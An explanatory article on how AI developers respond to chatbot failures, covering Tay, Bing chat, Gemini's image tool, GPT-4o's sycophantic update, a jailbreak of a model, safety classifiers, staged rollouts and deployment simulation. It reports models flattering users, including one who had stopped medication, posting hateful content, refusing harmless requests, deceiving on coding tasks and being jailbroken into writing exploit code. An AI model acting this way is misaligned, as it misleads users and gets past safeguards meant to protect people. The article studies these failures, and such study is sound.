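# How AI companies regulate themselves after chatbot failures: staged rollouts, red teams, jailbreak bounties and ethics boards

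## What counts as a chatbot failure, and what can a developer change?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. A chatbot failure happens when the program does something in public that its developer did not want or should have prevented. The developer usually responds before any court or regulator does. An early and well-known case is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016.

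Microsoft aimed Tay at young adults, modelled its speech on a teenage girl's, and let it learn from the people who talked to it. Within hours, users had led it to post offensive messages. The AFP report *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) lists support for Nazis, sexual comments and insults aimed at women and black people among its posts. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reports that Tay also denied the Holocaust and abused a prominent female game developer. Many of the posts repeated text that users had given it, but Tay composed some itself. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch, by which time it had posted more than 96,000 times. The company deleted the offensive posts, but screenshots of them survived.

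Microsoft apologised, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", and said it would bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days after the apology, staff accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It flooded its followers with a repeated message until Microsoft withdrew it again. In December 2016, the company launched a successor, Zo.

Microsoft blamed Tay's failure on an attack. The bot's design is at least as plausible a cause, since Microsoft had built it to learn from strangers in public and had given it little guidance on what not to repeat. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy took roughly that view at the time. The diagnosis matters because anticipating malice better is a sensible response to an attack, but it leaves open whether a bot should learn from strangers at all.

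### Three kinds of failure

Some failures arise without anyone trying to cause them. In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT had begun to put goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Because the habit was harmless, the company could publish the whole investigation without embarrassment, which makes it a convenient case to study.

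Other failures happen only when a user tries to cause them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found one for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The safeguards should have stopped this, although Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it a borderline case and reports that several weaker models could do the same.

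In a third group of failures, the harm follows from how the product works, even when nobody attacks it and no single reply stands out. The clearest worry concerns AI companions, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines as systems that simulate personal relationships, for instance to offer emotional support. A general assistant can come to play the same role. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, describes the case of Adam Raine, who began using ChatGPT at 16 and within weeks had made it his main confidant. His parents allege in a lawsuit that it went on to help him plan his death. The harm they allege built up over months of conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors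 such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

What a developer can change depends largely on the kind of failure. When nobody is trying to cause a failure, similar questions keep producing it, so the developer can reproduce it, look for a cause and check whether a change has fixed it. With a jailbreak, a person will try something else once the first method is blocked, and there may be very many methods. Blocking the reported one is worth doing, but Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. Neither approach deals with harms that come from the product's design. If someone comes to depend on a chatbot, for example, every individual message may pass every filter. The company then has to change what the product remembers, how warmly it talks or who may use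 it, or decide whether to offer it at all.

### What a developer can change, and how fast

Developers have roughly five levers. The fast ones leave the model as it was, and the one that changes the model takes longest.

The quickest change a developer can make is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt is plain text, so a new version can go out within hours. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI changed the prompt late on Sunday night and began a slower repair on Monday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, said it had "tweaked the prompts" (quoted in Willison, 2025) after Grok 4 began searching for Elon Musk's opinions when users asked for its own.

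A prompt edit changes the text a model is given but not the tendencies it learned in training. For example, OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of its goblin problem, so it added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool. It also published a command that users could run to remove the instruction and let the goblins return.

Because the prompt is easy to change, it is easy to get wrong. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt when Grok denied the Holocaust in May 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Two months later, an update restored outdated instructions, and Grok praised Hitler. That update was live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay was.

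Limiting access or features can be just as fast if the limit is crude. xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July 2025, the day the antisemitic posts peaked. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes a week in summer 2026 when large companies pulled new AI features within days. Selective limits are harder to impose. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government learned of the Amazon jailbreak and ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, and most users didn't get it back until 1 July. Withdrawing a product stops the harm but doesn't repair anything, and people who were using it safely lose it too.

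Companies that distribute chatbots can also remove them. Apple removed Talkie, a companion app with 11 million monthly users, from its App Store after reports that the app's characters had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children, according to Sorace (2026) in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*.

A rollback returns all users to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to do this with GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. A rollback undoes everything the update changed, including improvements, and brings back any problems the older version had. It also works only if there is a good version to go back to, and there was no obvious one for the goblin habit, which had grown across several releases.

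Adding a safety classifier takes longer. This is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers can presumably make an existing one stricter quite quickly, but training a new one takes weeks. Anthropic trained, tested and shipped one between the order of 12 June and the return of Fable 5 on 1 July. In more than 99% of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon reported.

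The new classifier doesn't change the model behind it, but it does inconvenience other users. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it acknowledged that the new one would interrupt routine coding more often. Each of these interruptions is a false positive, which means a safeguard has blocked a harmless request by mistake.

How much computing and how many refusals a safety classifier adds depends on its design. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version for Anthropic's models added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage successor, which runs a check that needs very little computing on every exchange and has a fuller classifier behind it. Its computing overhead was 3.5%,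 measured relative to the previous generation, and it refused 0.05% of real requests. These figures are averages, and a programmer who works on security all day will have harmless requests refused far more often than someone asking for recipes.

Retraining is the slowest of the five levers and the only one that alters the model's dispositions. According to OpenAI, developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then have it write many responses, score these with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI shipped five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, which suggests a cycle of two or three months. The result depends on the whole mix of rewards. In the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, several changes that had each looked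 beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. Retraining can remove a tendency at its source if the developer has found it, but it offers no guarantee about behaviour that nobody thought to reward or test.

All these times start when a developer knows what to change, and finding that out can take much longer than the repair. OpenAI saw the goblins in November but found their cause only after launching GPT-5.4, which it did by March. Sometimes there is no identifiable developer to look for the cause. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, reported that a plush toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm, and that nobody could establish who makes the toy.

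### Why a model does not take repairs like ordinary software

An engineer who finds a bug in ordinary software can usually point to the faulty lines, correct them, and run a test that failed before and now passes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, an April 2026 post-mortem on its programming tool, includes one such repair and one of a quite different kind.

One fault was an ordinary bug in code meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The code instead cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the tool seemed forgetful. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, then fixed it. The other fault came from a sentence in the system prompt that asked for shorter answers. The sentence contained no error, and several weeks of internal testing found no problem with it. Anthropic shipped it on 16 April.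 Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and measured each version on a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the sentence on 20 April.

Traditional software deterministically follows instructions that people write explicitly, whereas an AI system runs on probabilistic rules it has learned from vast quantities of data, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The same request can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. A repair therefore changes the probability of a bad answer, which is why Anthropic reports the success of its new classifier as a percentage.

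Often, no single line of code causes a chatbot failure. In Grok's July 2025 failure, xAI did identify the lines responsible, but they were English sentences in the chatbot's instructions. One told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging, and contained nothing antisemitic. The trouble came from how the model acted on it in threads that already held extremist posts. xAI's engineers could find that out only by experiment, as they explained in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

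The other difficulty is that training can have side effects. OpenAI unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, yet the habit also grew in responses where the personality was switched off. Some of the model's answers that mentioned goblins then went back into its training data, which strengthened the habit further.

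In emergent misalignment, a more worrying form of the same spread, training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly across many unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could partly predict the pattern of bad behaviour from the model's internal activity before the training, so developers may eventually get some warning. Experiments of this type usually train models on deliberately bad examples, such as insecure code, so they probably overstate the danger of a well-meant repair.

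Some people think AI flaws don't need a category of their own. On this view, which Piao and colleagues also describe, only the outcome counts, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model. That seems right for leaks, but it helps less with flattery or dependence, where people disagree about what the correct output would have been. Even where they agree, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, and testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system can fail, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

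### Self-regulation

Self-regulation means measures that no law requires. Voluntary and required measures can be hard to separate within a single episode. Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with an unusually wide safety margin, but a government order later forced it to restrict the model.

Companies now usually respond to chatbot failures with four voluntary practices. In a staged rollout, a company releases a model or feature to progressively larger groups of users and decides at each step whether to continue. A red team is a group of people or programs that the company uses to find ways to make the system fail before real users or attackers do. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws that qualify under published rules, and some bounties now cover jailbreaks. Ethics boards and safety committees review planned releases, with varying power to stop them.

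Staged rollouts, red teams, jailbreak bounties and ethics boards are more promising than the levers available to developers, because they could in principle catch a failure before it reaches the public. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence that such practices work in the real world remains limited, partly because companies report so few incidents. It is therefore unclear whether they prevent chatbot failures or mostly help companies repair them one case at a time.

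## What do companies do in the first days after a failure?

After a public failure, a company usually goes through six steps. It notices the problem, contains it, diagnoses the cause, explains it to the public, promises changes, and eventually releases the product again or releases a successor. The order varies, but containment often comes early because a company can switch something off without knowing why it went wrong. Microsoft took most of these steps with Tay in 2016, but three later cases show them in more detail.

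### Bing chat, February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology. In long conversations, the chatbot made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe the episode as an early warning for OpenAI.

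Microsoft publicly explained its chatbot's problem before containing it. A little over a week after the launch, it wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023) that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into unwanted answers. Microsoft suggested that very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes copies the user's tone. The post also reported that 71% of testers' ratings of the AI answers were positive, so the ratings gave little indication of the problem.

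To contain the problem, Microsoft limited users on 17 February to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. The limits did not change the model itself. Microsoft argued in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* (2023) that few people would notice them, since most found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But the problems started at around 15 questions, or 30 messages, so the share of conversations long enough to go wrong was probably higher than 1%.

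Many users did notice the limits and asked for longer chats. Four days later, Microsoft raised them to 6 and 60. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* (2023), it said it was running a preview because internal testing would not typically turn up such long conversations. That is a reasonable argument for a preview but a weaker excuse for the internal testing, because employees can hold long conversations too.

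Microsoft kept raising the limits, to 15 questions per session and 150 per day in March (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*), and to 20 and 200 by the end of that month (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, 2023). A session could again run past the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first seen problems. By then, Microsoft had let users choose a tone, from "Precise" to "Creative", and had said it was improving the model. But it had not reported in its February posts how often long sessions went wrong, so outsiders had no baseline for judging whether the problem had shrunk.

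### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Users soon posted its pictures of black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. The tool also often refused to draw white people, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). By 22 February, Google had paused the feature, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, but only for pictures of people.

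A day later, a senior vice president explained the failure in a post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image generators, partly so that a request for, say, football players would produce people of more than one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range of ethnicities was plainly wrong, such as those with a historical setting. The model had also become more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests.

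Google caused the first of these faults by applying a correction for bias too broadly. Many image collections used in training contain mostly white people, or show most doctors as men, and a model trained on them tends to do the same. Raghavan didn't explain why testing before launch had missed this fault, although a few requests for historical figures would probably have exposed it.

On 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff structural changes, better launch processes, and more testing and red-teaming. Google planned to let Gemini generate pictures of people again within weeks, but took six months. The feature returned at the end of August with a new image model, Imagen 3, and narrower terms, which Google described in *New in Gemini* (2024). Only paying subscribers got access at first, starting in English. Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable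 people, any depiction of minors, and excessively violent or sexual scenes. It said it had improved its test sets and run red-team exercises, but published no results with the announcement. Free users began to get the feature about a year after the pause, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

Google seems to have handled a text failure from the same week differently. Gemini had declined to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Within days, it answered that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths. Google may have made a broader change, but a corrected answer to one notorious question is poor evidence of that.

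Raghavan said he could not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results, but he promised that Google would act whenever it identified an issue. This commits Google to fixing the failures it finds, but not to any particular level of prevention.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. Other replies were more worrying. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT responded with pride and praise to a user who reported having stopped medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

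OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the update had failed. It edited the system prompt that night, began the rollback on Monday 28 April, and published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), on Tuesday. On 2 May it published a much fuller post-mortem, a written account of what failed, why the company missed it and what it would change.

**How the combined changes led to sycophancy.** OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and tests that. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. What a model learns depends on how much weight each reward signal has,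 and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.8 points towards flattery. The honest answer still scores higher by 1.2 points with any one change and by 0.4 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.4, and training starts to favour it. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

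OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who were on a New York Times team that interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a simpler account. They report that OpenAI's teams found training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different repairs. OpenAI could turn down a single signal if that was at fault, but a faulty combination would require a test that can detect flattery in every combined model.

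The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good because none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, included a rule against sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, not for problems with ordinary requests such as advice on a business idea.

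OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small random share of users while the rest kept the old one. Users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. But the test measured approval and use, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on approval, so a good result was likely whether the model had become more helpful or merely more flattering.

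OpenAI overruled a warning from its own testers when it launched this version. Before each launch, employees who specialise in model behaviour talk to the new version at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them felt that this one was slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss the sycophancy problem.

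Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion didn't count as part of the formal testing, but they describe different problems. According to OpenAI, managers had to weigh a vague feeling against good numbers. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified the fault and it launched anyway, so a new test would have addressed only part of the problem. OpenAI has since said that launching was the wrong call.

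The rollback, too, was only a partial fix. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. It is unclear how many were related to the April update, which was fully live for only a few days. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default.

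### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

OpenAI made around ten distinct promises in its two posts. In July 2025, former US government technologists writing for Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept them. Readers can check some of the promises against OpenAI's later system cards, which describe how it tested its models.

OpenAI's clearest success was keeping its promise to train and test against sycophancy. For GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

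These are large improvements, but training against a score can teach a model to flatter in ways the score doesn't measure. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, raises this worry but accepts that subtler flattery is better than the blatant kind. OpenAI has also become less open about the results. The safety sections of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) give no separate sycophancy score, and the contents list of *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) has no section on sycophancy, though the company may still run the test internally.

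OpenAI also promised to expand its tests to catch problems beyond sycophancy, but it did so late. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 without dedicated tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot or for conversations with people who show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI created these tests afterwards and ran them on the August model, which scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on mental health, where 1 would mean that no answer broke OpenAI's rules. An October update scored 0.976 and 0.926, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the low scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations went wrong. But these problems were closely related to the one in April, and OpenAI had written in May that it needed to take more care with people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

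OpenAI's most important promise was to let problems with a model's behaviour, such as its hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. A decision in August 2026 came close to testing this promise. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on simulated long conversations about self-harm, a statistically significant drop from 0.967 for the model it was replacing. Experiments with real users showed no increase in bad answers, so OpenAI launched the update and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

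That looks like April 2025 again, with good results from real users outweighing a warning from elsewhere. But some differences favour OpenAI. In the 2026 experiments, it checked for undesirable answers as well as whether users were happy, which is also evidence that it kept its promise to improve its A/B tests. The offline test was deliberately hard, and the new model still did better on it than the May 2026 version, which had scored 0.852. The launch may well have been reasonable. But OpenAI gave no score below which it would have held the update back, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the promise.

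OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for interested users to try a model before launch. It collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Such feedback is useful, but selected partners may use a model quite differently from someone who confides in ChatGPT every night.

OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce even subtle updates and explain their limitations, at least in the cases examined here. In the August 2026 card, it scored the May and June updates separately and disclosed the worse self-harm result on launch day. It also let users choose between personalities, as promised. One of these, "Nerdy", later helped cause ChatGPT's goblin habit, a much milder failure than the one the personalities were meant to remedy.

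The remaining promises are hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term user satisfaction, measure more closely whether models follow the Model Spec, and build more guardrails for honesty. The GPT-5 card does include tests for deception, which are relevant to the promise about honesty. On a set of coding tasks, OpenAI classed 17% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning model as deceptive, compared with 47% for its predecessor. OpenAI made only a weak commitment to giving the public a democratic say in ChatGPT's default behaviour, saying it was "exploring" ways to do so.

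### What makes a post-mortem useful?

Unlike an apology, a useful post-mortem gives outsiders enough information to judge whether the failure could happen again. The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first post "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Most of the difference comes from dates, a specific cause, the signals the company missed, and commitments that someone else can check.

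| Account | Dates | Cause | Missed signals | Checkable commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2023 | Dates of the limits, but not of the first warning | Confusion in long chats, copying the user's tone | Says internal tests would not typically find such long chats | Longer chats, a choice of tone |
| Raghavan, February 2024 | Launch three weeks earlier, no further timeline | A correction applied too broadly, growing caution | None | "Extensive testing", with no detail |
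| OpenAI, 29 April 2025 | "Last week" | Too much focus on short-term feedback | None | A choice of personalities |
| OpenAI, 2 May 2025 | Day by day | Several changes that weakened the main reward signal | Good test results, testers' unease | Sycophancy tests, fuller release notes |

Missed signals are probably the most valuable of the four, and the most embarrassing to publish. They can reveal a weakness in how the company approves every model, such as a habit of trusting approval ratings over experienced testers, whereas a cause shows engineers what to repair in one model. Outsiders can use the dates to check the rest of the account against what users and employees remember.

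OpenAI's second post still left important questions unanswered. Writers at Georgetown Law asked who had approved the update, what score it had needed to pass, and which internal reports had warned about sycophancy. They also asked how OpenAI had told affected users that ChatGPT might have fuelled their anger or encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and most presumably never read the company's blog.

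## What can a staged rollout catch before everyone is exposed?

OpenAI gave its flattering GPT-4o update to all ChatGPT users within two days. A slower release would have kept most of them on the old version for longer, but that would have helped only if someone had recognised the problem in the meantime. Whether anyone does depends on who tries the new version, for how long, and what the company measures.

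### From staff to everyone

A full rollout has five stages, though companies often skip or merge some of them. Employees use the new version first. They know what the model should do and can describe a fault in detail, but there are few of them and they don't use a chatbot the way the public does. The company then decides whether the model is fit to show to outsiders.

Next, the company invites testers, typically business customers or specialists, who bring tasks that staff would not think of. If they find a problem, the company can retrain the model, add a safeguard or drop a feature before it makes any public promise. The company then opens the model to people who opt in to a preview. This is often the first time strangers use the model however they like. Microsoft learned at this stage that Bing had trouble with very long conversations.

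People who opt in tend to be enthusiasts, so the company next gives the new version to a small random share of users, who are far more representative of all users. With an A/B test, the company can check whether a rise in complaints comes from the new model or from something else that week. It then expands the group, keeps it the same size or returns everyone in it to the old version. The last stage is general release, after which a rollback affects every user.

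There is no standard timetable for how long each stage should last. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), developers are supposed to use the time between stages to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. Substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and a company under commercial pressure will rarely wait for years.

Companies can also stage a release by feature or by how much they trust the user. A fault reaches fewer people if the company limits who has access, and limiting features restricts what the fault can do. When Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, it limited both who could use the feature and what it could do.

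If the danger is instead that people will misuse a model that works as intended, it makes more sense to release it first to trusted users chosen individually. A random 1% of users will include about 1% of the criminals, and one criminal with a powerful hacking tool may be enough to do serious harm.

Some staged rollouts have little to do with safety. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then remove it until there was enough computing capacity to restore it. Anthropic said demand would be high and hard to predict.

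### GPT-2 and the first staged release of a language model to attract wide attention

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text in a plausible style, but declined to publish the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce convincing fake news, among other things. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

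OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, which came first, had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and to give society time to adapt.

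OpenAI staged this release by capability, publishing one model size at a time. Anyone could download each version as soon as it appeared, and OpenAI could not take it back, so it could only decide whether to publish the next size. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

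In August, OpenAI said three things would influence its decision on the full model: research by four partner institutions, how people used the 774-million-parameter version, and conversations with researchers and policymakers. Some of the early research made the company more cautious. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would.

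By November, the Cornell researchers had asked readers to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a 10-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more willing to release it.

Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy to be useful. OpenAI published the full model anyway, along with the detector.

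OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. That limitation weakens the finding considerably, because a developer has no record of what people ask a model they have downloaded and run on their own machines, and OpenAI's research had just shown how hard it is to recognise the model's output elsewhere. Misuse may still have been rare, perhaps because GPT-2 was not very good.

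The delay also depended on other developers. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI cooperated by holding back their largest versions. Other organisations released larger models before November, but OpenAI kept to its timetable, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

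A leak can end a staged rollout early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the model itself. Someone leaked the model 12 days later.

### How many conversations does it take to notice a fault?

With a hosted chatbot, the developer can at least see the conversations, and some simple arithmetic shows how far this helps. Suppose that a bad behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, and that the company notices a share *d* of the occurrences. A given conversation then has a probability of *pd* of producing a failure that the company notices. If conversations are independent, the chance of noticing the behaviour at least once in *n* of them is

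1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

The figures below are illustrative and assume that the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations.

| Share of occurrences noticed | Conversations | Chance of noticing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | about 10% |
| 100% | 100,000 | about 63% |
| 100% | 300,000 | about 95% |
| 1% | 300,000 | about 3% |
| 1% | 30 million | about 95% |

A 95% chance of catching a failure takes about 3/*pd* conversations. To reach 300,000 conversations in the early stages, two hundred invited testers would each need to hold 1,500 and report every fault they met. Invited testers are therefore useful for finding common problems and for trying tasks where someone already expects trouble, but they are unlikely to come across a rare failure by chance.

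Releasing a model to a small random share of users works better, but it may still take a long time to reveal a fault. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to a new model, which has a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If the company notices 1% of occurrences, it needs 30 days for a 95% chance of noticing the fault. A one-week stage would miss it about half the time.

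A staged rollout reduces the number of failures that happen after the company first notices one, but not the number that happen before. If the company notices 1 failure in 100, about 100 will have happened on average by the time it notices one, whether that takes a day or several weeks. Suppose it then needs a day to react. On general release, the model would fail another 1,000 times that day, but only 10 times if 1% of conversations used it.

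The share of failures that the company notices therefore matters at least as much as the size of the group. Raising that share from 1% to 10% would shorten the wait in this example from 30 days to 3 and cut the average number of failures before the company notices one from 100 to 10. A company can raise it by making failures easier to report, or by having another AI system read a large sample of conversations.

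The formula is optimistic because it counts a fault as caught after a single sighting. One strange answer among millions looks like noise, and engineers may need to see several before they suspect a pattern. Conversations also aren't fully independent. A fault may affect only people who write in a particular language or use a particular feature, and a trial that leaves those people out won't reveal it.

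### What stays invisible

Some harms are hard to detect at any stage because nobody reports them. A person who gets a confident but wrong answer about a medicine may never learn that it was wrong. Someone who has confided in a chatbot may be too ashamed to complain. Some victims, such as the recipient of a fraudulent email written by a chatbot, aren't users and so can't report the harm through its feedback button.

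A short rollout will miss harms that take months to develop, however many people it includes. If a person comes to depend on a chatbot over six months, a two-week trial will end before there is anything to notice. To find such harms, a company would have to follow the same people for months, and preferably keep a comparable group on the old version. That is possible, but it conflicts with the short intervals between releases.

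Users may also like the behaviour that harms them. Good ratings and frequent visits then hide the harm, as in the A/B test of GPT-4o. A larger test of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company needs a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as a grader that looks for flattery, but it can build one only if someone has already thought of flattery as a risk.

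### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can get some of the benefit of a large trial without exposing anyone to the new model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. The developer takes past conversations with an older model, removes its last answer from each, and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts the bad replacements.

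The result is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release, made without showing users any of the sampled answers. OpenAI can later check the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model. In the formula, *d* can be close to 1 for any behaviour the graders recognise reliably, because they read every answer in the sample.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. They registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted for the other three releases.

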